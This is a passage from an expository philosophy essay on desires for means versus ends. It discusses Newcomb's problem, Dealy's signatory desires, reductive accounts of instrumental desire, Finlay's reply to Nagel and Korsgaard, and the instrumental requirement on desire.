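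Defenders of the evidential theory reply that she would be using the wrong figures. She already knows that she likes coffee, and her liking it is what suggests that she has the gene. Once she takes this into account, drinking coffee gives her no further evidence of the gene, so the evidential theory also allows her to drink it. Philosophers call this the "tickle defence" because it relies on a noticeable feeling, such as a craving, that already provides the evidence. The defence works well for the coffee drinker, but critics mentioned in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* point out that it works less well for people who do not know their own desires.

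### Newcomb's problem

In 1960 the physicist William Newcomb devised a puzzle on which the two theories disagree more clearly. A person faces a transparent box containing £1,000 and a blue box whose contents they cannot see. They may take only the blue box or both. The night before, a demon scanned their brain and predicted what they would do. She put £1,000,000 in the blue box if she predicted that they would take only that box, and left it empty if she predicted that they would take both. Her past predictions have nearly always been right.

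Suppose the person is 95% confident in the demon's prediction. On the evidential theory, taking only the blue box is worth 0.95 × £1,000,000 = £950,000, while taking both is worth (0.05 × £1,001,000) + (0.95 × £1,000) = £51,000, so the person should take only the blue box. On the causal theory, they should take both. The demon has already filled the blue box or left it empty, and either way taking the other box too makes the person £1,000 richer.

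People who favour taking one box point out that nearly everyone who does so leaves with a million. Their opponents answer that people who fly business class are generally richer than people who fly economy, but nobody gets rich by flying business class. The opponents also imagine a friend who has seen inside the blue box and wants the chooser to get as much money as possible. Whatever she saw, she would advise taking both boxes.

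Causal decision theorists complain that the evidential theory encourages "managing the news", as Gallow explains in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*. The evidential theorist Richard Jeffrey saw no real difference between preferring an act and preferring the news of it, "for you make the news". People do make the news about their own acts, but the person facing the boxes in Newcomb's problem does not cause one of them to contain a million.

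Philosophers have disagreed about the puzzle for more than fifty years, but taking only the blue box is not a means to filling it on either theory. Someone who wants to take only that box because doing so would indicate that it contains a million therefore has a signatory desire rather than a desire-as-means, whether or not it is rational to act on it.

### Producing a sign on purpose

People seldom try to produce the signs they want, because doing so usually makes the signs worthless. Dealy remarks that nobody can get a sign that their job application has succeeded by faking an email in their own inbox, and asks what would follow if someone could produce a sign without making it worthless.

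In his main example, Donny believes that an almost infallible predictor has mailed him a million dollars if, and only if, she predicted that he would bowl a strike tonight. Donny doesn't expect to enjoy a strike. He thinks that it would keep him awake all night with worry. He wants one only as a sign that the money is on its way. Dealy argues that Donny has a reason to go bowling:

1. If a person wants some outcome and believes that an act is, or might be, a means to it, they have a reason to do that act.
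2. Donny wants to bowl a strike.
3. He believes that bowling is a means to bowling a strike.
4. So he has a reason to bowl.

This reason is subjective, meaning that it depends on what Donny believes. Unusually, he has it even though he thinks nothing he does tonight will help him get anything he wants for its own sake. He wants the strike because he believes it would be a sign of the money, but he has a reason to bowl because he believes bowling could cause a strike.

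The argument seems to depend on the first step. A critic could accept that Donny wants a strike and still see nothing wrong with his staying at home. Dealy replies that it doesn't matter why Donny wants the strike. The desire is reasonable, he has no reason to do anything else, and he is refusing to do the one thing he thinks could satisfy it.

But it seems to matter why he wants it. Jane has a reason to exercise because exercise would improve her health, whereas a strike would not put any money in the post. If Donny stayed at home and said that the cheque was either on its way or not, he would sound quite sensible.

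Dealy replies more convincingly to the objection that it is irrational to want a mere sign. Parents hope that a newborn's medical tests will be negative because that would show that the baby is healthy, and nobody thinks them irrational. A critic might say that it is rational to want only one's ends and their causes, but Dealy answers that this assumes what the critic needs to prove. Saying that only ends are worth wanting would not help the critic either, since that would make it irrational to want a dental appointment.

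Dealy thinks that asking whether Donny "really wants" a strike, or only the money, can mean different things. If the question is whether his thoughts keep returning to a strike and whether he would be disappointed to miss one, he can truthfully say that he wants it. If the question is what he ultimately hopes to get, he will say that he wants to be rich.

Another objection to Dealy is that Donny's desire for money, together with his belief that bowling would be a sign of it, may be enough to give him a reason, without any desire for a strike. Dealy rejects this because he thinks that action should aim at making the world more as one wants it to be. He admits that this is a clash of basic intuitions. To show that the two views differ, he imagines a "stoic causalist", who has no desire to do something merely because doing it would be a sign of something good. This person would still have a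 reason to do it on the rival view, but not on Dealy's.

### Why such reasons are inferior

Dealy does not think that producing signs should compete on equal terms with pursuing ends. Walter wants only the pleasures of food and drink. He believes that a predictor who is right about 90% of the time has sent him a coupon if she predicted that he would stay at home. The coupon is for a sandwich, a beer and a dessert, which would give him 10 units of pleasure. If he goes bowling, his friends will buy him a sandwich and a beer, which would give him 9 units. Staying at home would produce only a sign of the 10 units, while going bowling would produce the 9 units themselves. Dealy thinks that Walter must go bowling, even though Walter desires the sign about as strongly as the meal from his friends.

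On this view, a reason that comes from an intrinsic desire can trump one that comes only from an extrinsic desire, and the trumped reason then has no weight. Dealy leaves open whether a very strong desire for a sign could avoid being trumped. If even a mild wish for a quiet evening could cancel Donny's reason to bowl, that reason would matter only when he had nothing else to gain or lose, or when his other reasons were evenly balanced.

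Dealy illustrates such a tie with a man called the Dude, who wants only pleasure. The Dude would get 9 units from bowling at Alley B, 9 from a long bath at home, and nothing from bowling at Alley A. A predictor, again about 90% reliable, has mailed him a spa pass worth 10 units if she predicted Alley A, or eight dollars, worth 1 unit, if she predicted Alley B. On Dealy's view, going to Alley A is a sign of the spa pass, but that sign is trumped. Going to Alley B is a sign of the eight dollars, and this breaks the tie between Alley B and the bath, so the Dude should go to Alley B. On the causal theory, the bath would be just as good.

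The evidential theory favours Alley B too. Dealy takes it to permit Alley A as well, and so believes that this case also counts against it, but he reaches that result by rounding. If the predictor is wrong 10% of the time, the Dude might go to Alley B and still find a spa pass in the post. Assuming her mistakes are spread evenly over the other options, Alley B is worth about 10.4 units on the evidential theory, the bath 9.5 and Alley A 9.

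Walter's case does not distinguish the two views either, unless the predictor is more reliable. With a 10% chance that the coupon is in the post anyway, going bowling is worth 10 units on the evidential theory and staying at home is worth 9. But if the predictor were right 99% of the time, staying at home would be worth 9.9 and going bowling 9.1. An evidential theorist would then tell Walter to stay at home, while Dealy would still tell him to go bowling.

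## Whether a desire-as-means is more than an end plus a belief

Fyfe thinks that someone who wants to stop at the store because they want steak for supper has only one desire, for the steak, and no second desire for the stop. In the Atheist Ethicist post on beliefs and values, he says that we could replace any statement about a desire-as-means with a longer one about ends and beliefs, and he thinks the longer one leaves nothing out. "I want to stop by the store" would become "I want steak for supper", followed by the beliefs that connect the store with the steak.

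On this reductive view, a desire-as-means is nothing more than the desire for an end together with a belief about how to achieve it, much as a pair of shoes is nothing more than two matching shoes. On the rival view, the end and the belief produce a further desire. That desire can persist after the person gives up the belief, whereas on the reductive view the desire-as-means ends when the belief does.

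### Versions of the reductive view

Michael Smith defended the reductive view in his half of *Instrumental desires, instrumental rationality* (Smith and Harcourt 2004), arguing that a desire-as-means is just a desire for an end and a means-end belief "standing in a suitable relation". He needed this qualification because people can have the desire and the belief without connecting them. A woman may want to get fitter and know that cycling would help, yet never think of this when she decides how to travel to work.

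Arpaly and Schroeder wrote in 2014 that desires-as-means are mere manifestations of a person's intrinsic desires and beliefs, with no interesting features of their own. In 2017 Sinhababu denied that the combination of an intrinsic desire and a belief should count as a desire at all. Smith can say that the shopper really wants to stop at the store, while Sinhababu considers this a loose way of speaking. Smith and Sinhababu agree about what is in the shopper's mind, so their dispute is largely about the word "desire".

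Cox defends a more cautious claim, that a desire-as-means consists at least partly of its base. He treats this as a hypothesis about how human minds happen to work, which a sufficiently advanced cognitive science could test. He also rejects the argument that he thinks most philosophers rely on, which he sets out using Jane and her exercise:

1. Necessarily, if Jane wants to stay healthy, believes that exercise is a means to health, and is fully rational, then she wants to exercise.
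2. The best explanation of this necessary connection is that her wanting to exercise consists in her having that desire and that belief and being fully rational.
3. So her wanting to exercise consists in those things.

Cox thinks the argument relies on two meanings of "fully rational". If the phrase means that Jane meets every requirement of rationality, the first step is true, but wanting to exercise is then part of what makes her fully rational. It would therefore be circular to say that the desire consists partly in her being fully rational. Cox compares this to paying taxes, which is part of obeying the law but does not itself consist partly in obeying the law.

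If "fully rational" means only that Jane is disposed to meet the requirements, the first step is false, because even when nothing interferes, a disposition produces its usual result only by natural law, not by strict necessity. Cox suspects that Smith's phrase "suitable relation" hides the same gap. Either the relation is too weak to guarantee the desire, or it already includes the desire.

### Nothing left to explain

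A simpler argument is that we don't need a separate desire for the means to explain what people do. Pruss (2010) credits this argument to Mark Murphy in *Instrumental desire*, a post on his blog. Philosophers attribute desires to people because desires explain actions. But if someone wants to be healthy and believes that jogging promotes health, we can already explain why they jog without adding a desire to jog.

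Heath White objected in the comments that having an end and a belief about the means often leads to nothing. White believed that ice cream would bring some pleasure but was not eating any. Pruss replied that White presumably had reasons to do something else, and White acknowledged confusing acting with being motivated to act. White then offered a better example, in which a person may want admiration and believe that spending every spare penny on leasing a Jaguar would win it, without being seriously motivated to lease one. Pruss answered that White would get the Jaguar if it were easier to afford. This is probably true, but White also asked how anyone could tell whether a person is weakly motivated to do something they never do, and Pruss agreed that the idea of motivation is obscure.

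Pruss also argues that a separate desire would count motivation twice. Suppose someone wants an end with a strength of 10 and is certain that one means is both necessary and sufficient for it. If they are rational, the desire for the end already gives them a motivation of strength 10 to take the means. If a separate desire for the means, also of strength 10, were added to this, their total motivation to take the means would be 20. But it is irrational to want the means more than the end it serves.

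White denied that a separate desire for the means would have to add any motivation, and this seems right. A desire for an end might motivate someone through a desire for the means, which would add no strength of its own, just as an employer who pays wages through a bank does not pay them twice. Pruss's argument works only against the view that the two desires motivate independently.

Cox makes a related argument that avoids this problem. Jane's desire for health, her belief about exercise and her rationality already dispose her to act as if she wanted to exercise. A further state of wanting to exercise would be redundant even if it added no extra strength, because it would not change what she is disposed to do. Cox adds, as a weaker consideration, that a mind needs fewer separate states if ends and beliefs are enough.

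Critics of the reductive view reply that a separate desire could help people remember what to do. A shopper who has memorised a list knows that they want eggs, milk and honey, but may not remember at that moment what the milk is for. If wanting milk were only wanting custard and believing that custard needs milk, it seems that nobody could recall wanting milk without also recalling the custard. It is simpler to suppose that the shopper has stored a desire for milk and can recall it alone.

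A defender can answer that wanting custard and knowing how to make it disposes the shopper to think of milk while in the shop. The critics admit that this is possible but find it contrived, and they compare the shopper's desire to a belief. Suppose someone believes that the museum is closed on Tuesdays and that today is Tuesday, and concludes that the museum is closed today. They can remember the conclusion after forgetting how they reached it, so it seems to be a separate belief. White made the same comparison, and remarked that all three arguments in Pruss's post have counterparts for belief, but nobody seems to defend the view that such a conclusion is nothing more than its premises.

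The comparison with belief is a serious problem for the reductive view, but the shopping list alone is not. A shopper who is not thinking about custard may still want it, just as people still know their phone number when they are not thinking about it. Even a shopper who has forgotten the custard for good will probably believe that the milk was for something they want, and this vaguer belief could replace the old one. To refute the reductive view, its critics need an example of someone who has lost part of the base altogether but still has the desire.

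### When the belief goes

Smith was struck that desires-as-means disappear as soon as a person loses either the end or the belief. If the end and the belief had merely caused the desire in the past, he saw no reason why it should disappear with them. Cox objects that some effects last only as long as their causes, as a light stays on only while the switch is on. But anyone who thinks desires-as-means work this way has to assume that the end and the belief keep sustaining them, which the reductive view doesn't require.

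Cox also expects that a causal connection of this kind would sometimes fail. People would then have "stray" desires, which survive after the ends or beliefs that produced them have gone. He says nobody has observed such desires, and he gives this argument more weight than any other.

Pruss reaches a similar conclusion from what he calls inertia in mental life. If a desire for a means were separate from the belief that supports it, the desire would last a little while after the person lost the belief. They would then want something as a means without believing that it led to anything they wanted, which Pruss assumes is impossible. White suggested that they might still believe it led to something or other they wanted. Pruss replied that a separate desire should last a little while even in someone who no longer thinks the means leads to anything worth having.

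Critics of the reductive view think that a desire-as-means can outlast the belief that produced it. They imagine a man who wants pleasure, believes that CoffeeWorld sells pleasant coffee, and so wants to go there next week. A friend tells him that the coffee is awful. He believes her, but treats this as general information and does not think about his plans. He says no when asked whether CoffeeWorld sells pleasant coffee, and yes when asked separately whether he wants to go there next week. If he were asked both questions together, he would probably notice the conflict and change his mind. Until then, he still wants to go, although he no longer has the belief that made him want to.

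Smith's "suitable relation" between an end and a belief does not help with this case. It allows for people who have both but have not formed the desire-as-means. The man at CoffeeWorld has that desire but lacks the belief, so the relation cannot hold.

Defenders could say instead that the visit has become an end, as ballet does for someone who takes it up to impress another person and comes to love it. But the man would drop the visit as soon as he remembered that he had wanted to go only for the coffee, whereas the dancer would keep dancing even after losing interest in the other person. So the man doesn't want the visit for its own sake.

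Another reply is that he no longer wants to visit CoffeeWorld and merely intends to. People tend to stick to their intentions without reconsidering them, which lets them make plans and coordinate with others, so an intention might well outlast the belief behind it. Critics answer that a person arguably cannot intend to do something they have no desire to do. Philosophers who separate intention from desire need not accept this, but the critics also have a version of the case that involves no intention. In this version, CoffeeWorld is in a distant country that the man never expects to visit, but he dreams of going because of its famous coffee. He could keep dreaming of it for a time after learning that the tourist board had invented its reputation.

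A defender might do better to question whether the man has lost the belief. People can rely on one belief in conversation and an incompatible one when making plans. Someone who knows that a bridge has closed may still plan a route across it. Perhaps the man believes the coffee is awful when he talks about it, but still assumes it is pleasant when he thinks about next week. If so, he still has the belief his desire depends on, and he is irrational because his beliefs conflict.

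This reply would save the reductive view, but it makes the view hard to test. Whenever a desire seemed to outlast a belief, a defender could say that the person still held the belief in some form, with the desire itself as the only evidence. Cox wants to treat the reductive view as an empirical hypothesis, so he can't rely on this reply every time.

CoffeeWorld is an invented case, so it does not show that anyone has observed a stray desire, but it is believable. Many people have kept looking forward to a party after hearing that the friend they hoped to meet there was not coming, until someone asked why they still wanted to go. Smith and Cox are probably right that desires-as-means usually vanish with the beliefs behind them, but the claim that they always vanish at once seems too strong.

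### Intention in place of desire

David Chan argued in 2004 that philosophers do not need the idea of an extrinsic desire. On his account, to desire something a person must see it as desirable in some way, and most people do not see a dental appointment that way. Someone who wants to avoid toothache desires to be free of pain and, having worked out how, intends to see the dentist. Chan held that an extrinsic desire would have no motivating role of its own and that there is no other reason to posit one. He thought that wanting an end and being set on a means differ enough to be separate kinds of mental state, and that we should call the first desire and the second intention.

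Chan's proposal makes sense of people who say, on the way to the dentist, that they don't want to go. It also fits the shopping list, which could list what the shopper intends to buy. It differs from the view that a desire-as-means is just an end and a belief, because an intention is a further state that can persist after the reasons for it are gone.

But people also want means that they cannot intend. A gardener may want rain because it would save the beans, though nobody can intend that it rain. This is as clear a case of wanting something for what it brings about as the dentist case. Smith made a similar point when he denied that instrumental rationality is mainly about intention or choice, since only some means-end beliefs concern actions a person could take. Chan could reply that the gardener merely wants the beans to live and believes that rain would help. But he would then need the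 reductive view for rain and his own view for dentists, although the two desires look much alike.

### Working for points

Experiments on rewards provide some evidence about how people treat means. In *Medium maximization*, Hsee and colleagues (2003) studied what they called a medium, such as points or money, which has no value in itself but which people receive for their effort and can trade for something they want. If people wanted a medium only for what it buys, adding one should not change their choices as long as it buys what they would have received without it.

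In one of the experiments summarised in AcaWiki's *Medium maximization*, students chose between a six-minute task that earned a gallon of vanilla ice cream and a seven-minute task that earned a gallon of pistachio. About three quarters chose the shorter task and the vanilla, which is generally the more popular flavour. Other students chose between the same tasks, but the shorter one earned 60 points and the longer one 100. They knew that 50 to 99 points would get them vanilla and 100 would get them pistachio.

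| | Six-minute task | Seven-minute task | What students chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without points | Vanilla | Pistachio | About three quarters chose six minutes |
| With points | 60 points, then vanilla | 100 points, then pistachio | More than half chose seven minutes |

The extra 40 points brought the students nothing except a different flavour, yet many worked longer to get them. The paper's three other studies found similar effects. Hsee and colleagues attribute the results to three illusions. A medium can make an option look better than it is, as 100 points look better than 60. It can make an uncertain reward look certain, because the person is sure to get the points even if the prize is in doubt. And it can hide diminishing returns, since the points may keep rising steadily with effort while the reward improves less and less.

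Money can have a similar effect. Spiller and Ariely (2020) cite research showing that people respond to changes in a stated price or wage even when its real value stays the same.

These results seem to support the view that a desire for a means is separate from its base. The students seem to have come to want points, and this desire guided their choice, much as wanting money can lead someone to take a well-paid job they hate. If wanting points were only wanting ice cream and believing that points would buy it, it would be hard to see why the points changed the students' choice.

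But unlike the man at CoffeeWorld, the students never stopped believing that the points would get them ice cream. Defenders of the reductive view can say that the higher number gave the students a mistaken belief about which option was better, which is close to how Hsee and colleagues explain the result. Some students may also have enjoyed getting the higher score for its own sake, in which case the points were partly an end. The experiment shows that people can give a means more weight than its results justify, but it does not settle what their desire for it consists of. A better test would be to cancel the exchange after students had begun working for points, make sure they understood this, and see whether any still wanted more points.

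### Losing a belief and losing a desire

On the reductive view, a person who stops believing that something is a means thereby stops wanting it as a means. When Fyfe's share buyer comes to believe that the company will soon be bankrupt, he has nothing further to change. On the rival view, he must also update his desire, and he can fail to do so if he is tired, busy or distracted.

Suppose a woman learns from her doctor that a vitamin she takes for her joints does nothing for them, and a month later she feels that she wants another bottle. If her desire is separate from her belief, she may have failed to connect the two. Reminding her why she wanted the vitamin might then help more than telling her again that it does nothing. A defender of the reductive view has to say that she is acting from habit or on an old intention, or that she never fully stopped believing that the vitamin helps. All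 of these happen, so her behaviour can fit either view.

The two views differ less about how such desires begin. Smith's qualification allows that someone can learn that cycling would make them fitter, want to be fitter, and still not want to cycle. On his version of the reductive view, gaining a desire-as-means therefore takes a belief and some further connection, which may never come about, but losing the belief is always enough to lose the desire.

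Fyfe later tried to leave beliefs out. In *Smith on Parfit* (2009), another post on his blog, he wrote that he had been wrong, and that a desire-as-means combines an end with the facts about how to achieve it. He imagined a thirsty woman about to drink from a glass that, unknown to her, contains poison. A stranger tells her, "You do not want to drink that". Fyfe thought the stranger was right, and that the woman only believed she wanted to drink it. He had hinted at this idea in his earlier post, where he said that a man who discovers that a painting is forged will admit that his statement "I want that painting" was false. If the man's desire had consisted of an end and a belief, the statement would have been true when he made it.

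Several readers disagreed with the new view. One asked what desire was moving the woman to drink if she did not want the contents of the glass. Another suggested that the stranger's remark really means that she ought not to drink it, given what she wants. The readers were right. The woman reaches for the glass because of what she believes is in it, and the poison does not help explain her action until she learns about it. Fyfe's new definition also implies that people desire things they have never heard of. Under it, a patient in 1900 who wanted to recover from an infection would have wanted an antibiotic that nobody had yet discovered.

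The stranger's remark is still useful, because it reminds the woman that her ends count against drinking. But a fact about causes can change what she does only once she believes it. On the rival view, she must also connect it with what she wants.

### Counting one desire twice

The dispute also affects theories of welfare. According to the desire-satisfaction theory, how well someone's life goes depends on how far they get what they want. If desires for means count as well as desires for ends, the theory can count one success twice.

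Imagine a prisoner who wants a hacksaw only because he thinks it will help him escape, and who wants to be free for its own sake. Suppose that each satisfied desire counts as one unit of welfare:

| What happens | Counting both desires | Counting only the end |
|---|---|---|
| He gets the hacksaw but stays in prison | 1 | 0 |
| He gets the hacksaw and escapes | 2 | 1 |
| He escapes without a hacksaw | 1 | 1 |

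Counting both the desire for freedom and the desire for a hacksaw gives the wrong results. It makes a prisoner with a useless hacksaw as well off as a free man without one, and it makes escaping with a hacksaw twice as good as escaping through an unlocked door. The man who walked out would not feel he had missed anything. If he wanted freedom only to see his children, freedom would be a means too, and only seeing them should count.

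The problem of double counting doesn't show which view of desire is correct, because both views can avoid it. The reductive view does so easily, since on that view there is no second desire to count. Someone who thinks the wish for a hacksaw is a separate desire can also leave it out of the count, by holding that only ends matter for welfare.

In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood (2019) doubts that a theory of welfare should leave out every desire-as-means. He imagines a father who very much wants to see A's on his son's report card. The son gets straight A's, and this seems good for the father. Yet the father may want the A's only for the sake of something else, even if he would have to think hard to say what it was.

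The example is not decisive, because the father may want the A's for several reasons. He might see them as a sign that his son is happy at school or as an instance of his son doing well, and he might also want them partly for their own sake. It is hard to imagine him being so pleased about the grades if he cared about them only as a means.

Heathwood's own proposal is to count only what a person finds genuinely appealing, and not what they are merely disposed to pursue. He describes a smoker who craves cigarettes for a month but resists because he knows they cause cancer. Every day the man gets what he most wants, which is not to smoke, yet he has a miserable month. Leaving out desires-as-means would explain this, since he avoids cigarettes only for the sake of his health. Heathwood explains it by saying that abstaining never appealed to him. The two proposals give different results for the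 father, who finds the A's appealing whatever he wants them for. But if the career he hopes they will lead to also appeals to him, Heathwood's theory would count both, and would still need some way to avoid counting the same good twice.

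## How wanting an end leads to wanting the means

A thirsty man puts a coin in a vending machine. He wants a drink and believes that the machine will give him one if he pays. Thomas Nagel argued in 1970 that this desire and belief are not enough to explain what he does, though most people would think they are. In a passage quoted in Stephen Finlay's *Motivation to the Means*, Nagel wrote that "it can seem mysterious that thirst should be capable of motivating someone" to put a coin in a slot. Thirst alone would not make the man do this, since he also has to understand money and vending machines. But adding that understanding does not explain how it combines with thirst to make him act.

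Nagel was asking about the "so" in "I want E; M would help to bring about E; so I want M". Both sides of the dispute over the reductive view face this question, because something must explain why wanting a drink moves the man to do anything other than drink, whether or not he has a separate desire to insert the coin.

### A being who sees the means and does nothing

Finlay lists three simple explanations of how wanting an end leads people to take the means. Human minds may just work so that wanting an end and having a belief about the means together move people to act. Or the want and the belief may produce a new desire for the means, which then moves people to act. Or people may have a general desire to take the means to their ends, whatever those ends are. Natural selection would have favoured such a desire.

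All three answers describe how human minds happen to work, and Nagel and Christine Korsgaard thought that this was not enough, because minds could have worked differently. In a passage from 1986 quoted in *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism*, Korsgaard imagines a being who could work out the means to her ends "but who was not motivated by it". She would want a drink, know that the machine sells drinks, and do nothing. We can also imagine creatures in whom the same thirst and belief produced an urge to unplug the machine. If our own response were only a fact about how our minds happen to work, it would be no more sensible than theirs. But paying is a sensible response to thirst, unlike unplugging the machine.

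Nagel and Korsgaard concluded that something besides desire and belief connects ends with means. On their view, the thirsty man can see that he has a reason to pay, and his capacity to respond to reasons moves him to do it. Finlay calls philosophers who hold this view rationalists. If they are right, the Humean view can't explain even why someone buys a drink, which ought to be its easiest case. That would make it harder to insist that moral action must depend on a desire.

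Humeans often reply that a reason for acting just is a desire together with a belief. Finlay thinks this reply confuses two meanings of "reason". Metal fatigue may be the reason why a plane crashed, but it does not count in favour of crashing. The man's thirst and his belief are reasons why he paid in the same sense. But he also saw that paying would get him a drink, which counted in favour of paying. Finlay agrees with the rationalists that people can act on such considerations, and that a theory of motivation has to allow for this.

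### Davidson's light switch

In Donald Davidson's best-known example, a man flips a switch because he wants to turn on the light. Flipping the switch and turning on the light are the same action under two descriptions, so there seems to be no gap between end and means. His motivation doesn't have to transfer from one to the other, because by flipping the switch he is already doing what he wanted to do.

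Finlay objects that this works only when the person wants to perform an action and the means is part of performing it. Many desires are for states of affairs. Someone who wants the watch in a shop window typically wants to own it, not to buy it, which is why they would be unwilling to give it away afterwards. A baseball fan wants the Chicago Cubs to win the World Series, and may play no part in that outcome. A parent who wants their children to be happy would be just as satisfied if the children made themselves happy. In these cases the means and the end are different events, and the means at best helps to cause the end. Putting a coin in a slot is also a different event from drinking, so Davidson's example does not answer Nagel.

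### Finlay's argument

Finlay's own answer starts from something that he thinks Nagel and Korsgaard accept, that wanting an end involves some motivation towards it. After all, they ask how this motivation gets from the end to the means. He then argues as follows:

1. To desire an end is, at least in part, to have motivation towards that end.
2. This cannot simply be motivation to do the end, because many ends, such as one's children being happy, are not things that anyone can do. It must be motivation towards making the end so.
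3. To believe that something is a means to an end is to believe that it is a way of making the end so, or part of a way.
4. So having motivation towards an end already is having motivation towards what one believes to be the means.

If this is right, nothing has to carry motivation from the end to the means. Korsgaard's being is impossible as described, because she would not want a drink if she felt no pull towards anything she thought would get her one. The creatures who unplug the machine are impossible too, if they know that this will leave them thirsty. Their urge might be real, but it would not come from wanting a drink. On Finlay's view, taking the means seems so appropriate and the alternatives so bizarre because a desire could not work in any other way.

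Nagel thought desire could directly produce a few natural results, such as drinking, but that actions requiring knowledge of coins and machines needed further explanation. Finlay answers that even drinking depends on a belief, because a person who swallows must believe there is liquid in their mouth. If desire needs nothing more than that belief to produce swallowing, Nagel needs a reason why it cannot work the same way with a belief about coins.

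A man who wants a drink and knows that inserting a coin will get him one is motivated to insert the coin only as a way of getting the drink. It may seem that he could feel nothing about inserting it, but Finlay thinks this impression comes from describing his action oddly. If asked what he was doing, he would say "getting a drink", not "inserting a coin" and certainly not "redistributing wealth". People can therefore take means they don't like at all, as they do when they go to the dentist.

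Finlay goes further and says that wanting the end can move someone to take the means without any desire for the means. His argument is therefore a better explanation of why people pursue means than of why they want them. Anyone who thinks a shopper has a separate desire for milk still has to explain where that desire comes from.

### Desires that nobody can act on

People who never act on a desire are a problem for the view that desire is motivation. Finlay imagines Jason, who wants a relationship with his brother's wife, Libby. Jason is a decent man who never flirts with her or tells anyone, and nobody could guess how he feels. Finlay finds his motivation in what goes on in his mind. When someone offers Jason a job abroad, he may for a moment count the distance from Libby against it, before recoiling from the thought. He may also avoid doing things that would lower her opinion of him. In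 such moments he is protecting his chances of a relationship with her, even though he never intends to pursue one.

Finlay's explanation is fairly easy to accept in Jason's case, because he could act if he chose to. It is harder to accept for desires about the past. A woman may wish that her father had lived to see her graduate, although she knows that nothing can bring this about. Finlay suggests that her mind automatically looks for a means even so, since some process of thought must bring to mind the knowledge that there isn't one. That may happen when she first has the wish. But she may feel it just as strongly twenty years later, and it is hard to believe that her mind is still looking for a means then.

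Finlay could reply, as other defenders of the motivational view do, that this is a wish and not a desire. This reply barely weakens his answer to Nagel, because nobody takes means to a past event and so there is no means-taking to explain.

A more serious objection is that looking for a means and worrying about a job offer are much less than putting a coin in a slot. Finlay answers that trying to bring something about requires moving closer to it from wherever one is. While the thirsty man doesn't know where to get a drink, looking around for a shop counts as trying. Once he has found a working machine and has a coin in his hand, he is still trying only if he pays. Other desires can stop him from paying. If his only coins are commemorative quarters that he prizes, he may prefer to stay thirsty.

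Finlay has a good answer to the case of a being who is never moved by any means to her ends, but he is less convincing about people who fail to connect a particular means to an end. A woman may want to get fitter and know that cycling would help, but never think of this when she plans her journey to work. She has some motivation to get fit but seems to have none to cycle. Step 4 holds only for beliefs that a person connects to the end, and people do not always make that connection.

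### The instrumental requirement on desire

The woman who never thinks of cycling seems to be missing something, and many philosophers would say that she is being less than fully rational. They have in mind a rule known as the instrumental requirement on desire:

- Rationality requires that, if you desire E and believe that M is a means to E, then you desire M.

Someone who wants a beer and believes that the pub sells it should, by this rule, want to go to the pub.

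"Rationality" here means only that a person's attitudes fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) distinguishes this coherence from having a reason to act. In its example, a madman wants a nuclear war more than anything else and knows that pressing a certain button would start one. If he intends to press it, his attitudes fit together, but it does not follow that he has any reason to press it. We can judge whether someone is coherent from what they want and believe, without knowing whether their beliefs are true or their ends are good.

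Philosophers have written much more about a similar rule for intentions, which usually covers only necessary means. Someone who intends to go to Alaska and knows that a plane would get them there need not intend to fly, because they may intend to go by sea. The rule for desires can also cover means that are not necessary, because people can coherently want things that exclude one another. The traveller can want to fly because it is quick and also want to sail because it is cheap.

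On the reductive view a desire-as-means is not a separate state, so the requirement can only be to connect one's ends with one's beliefs, not to form a further desire. Smith, in the Smith and Harcourt exchange, therefore describes instrumental rationality as coherence between the things people want as ends and their means-end beliefs. The requirement as stated also covers only missing desires. A further requirement would have to cover leftover ones, such as a wish to visit CoffeeWorld that remains after someone stops believing its coffee is good.

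### Bad ends

Suppose a politician intends to stay in power and believes that he can do so only if he intends to kill his rival. The rule "if you intend the end, you must intend the means" would require him to intend a murder. A similar rule for desires could require a man who wants to hurt his wife to want effective ways of hurting her.

Most defenders avoid this result by reading the rule as forbidding a combination of attitudes: wanting an end, believing that something is a means to it, and not wanting the means. Jonathan Way, in *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason*, states the version for intentions as a requirement either to intend the means or not to intend the end. Philosophers call this the "wide-scope" reading because the requirement covers the whole combination and does not single out the means. The politician who gives up his ambition satisfies the requirement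 as fully as the one who plots a murder, and so does the husband who stops wanting to hurt his wife.

Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, argues that this does not solve the problem. If the politician has a reason either to give up power or to plot the murder, then plotting the murder is one way of doing what he has reason to do, so he seems to have some reason to plot it. Perhaps the best reply is that being coherent is different from having a reason, just as the fact that a sentence would be grammatical is no reason to add it to an essay. But a defender of the requirement who says this has to accept that it is a standard for assessing people's attitudes that gives them no reason to change those attitudes.

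### Trivial means and terrible means

Suppose someone would quite like shorter fingernails and knows that a chainsaw would shorten them. The requirement, as stated, implies that this person is irrational unless they want to use the chainsaw. Any end can be reached in countless absurd ways, so under it a rational person would have countless pointless desires.

One remedy, limiting the rule to desires that might affect what the person goes on to intend, leaves out too much. Imagine some people are taking Sarah to a dentist against her will, to have a healthy tooth pulled. She wants to avoid pointless pain, and she knows that she would avoid it if they let her go. She has no choice, so wanting them to let her go will not affect what she does. But if she didn't care whether they let her go, something would be wrong with her attitudes.

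A better remedy is to apply the rule only when a person attends to the fact that something is a means to what they want. Sarah is almost bound to notice that her captors could let her go, but few people trimming their nails think of chainsaws. Attention determines only when the rule applies. Ceasing to attend to a means doesn't count as obeying the rule, because then people could become rational by ignoring whatever they were reluctant to want.

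According to the rule, anyone who does think of the chainsaw must want to use it a little. Defenders accept this and add that the desire can be extremely weak. But on the usual definition a desire is a disposition to act, and hardly anyone has even a slight disposition to trim their nails with a chainsaw. Heath White's question about how anyone could detect such a weak motivation applies here too.

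Terrible means raise the same difficulty more sharply. A man who wants a larger house might realize that he could buy one with his inheritance if he killed his father. Defenders say that rationality does require him to want to kill his father, but only very faintly compared with his desires not to. They think this sounds shocking only because such a weak desire is not worth mentioning.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same move in a debate about reasons. In one example, a college can improve its policy only if someone kills an old don who vetoes every change. It sounds wrong to say that his colleagues have any reason to kill him. Some philosophers reply that the colleagues do have a reason, and that it only sounds odd to mention it because the reasons against killing him are so much stronger. Others reject this explanation.

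The explanation is less convincing for desires than for reasons. There can be a reason for something even if nobody feels drawn to it, but a desire has to be in someone's mind. If the man notices that his father's death would pay for a house but has no wish at all for his father to die, he doesn't seem even slightly incoherent. Defenders can say that by "irrational" they mean only "less than perfectly coherent", but then it is hard to see why he should mind being irrational.

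### Means that defeat the end

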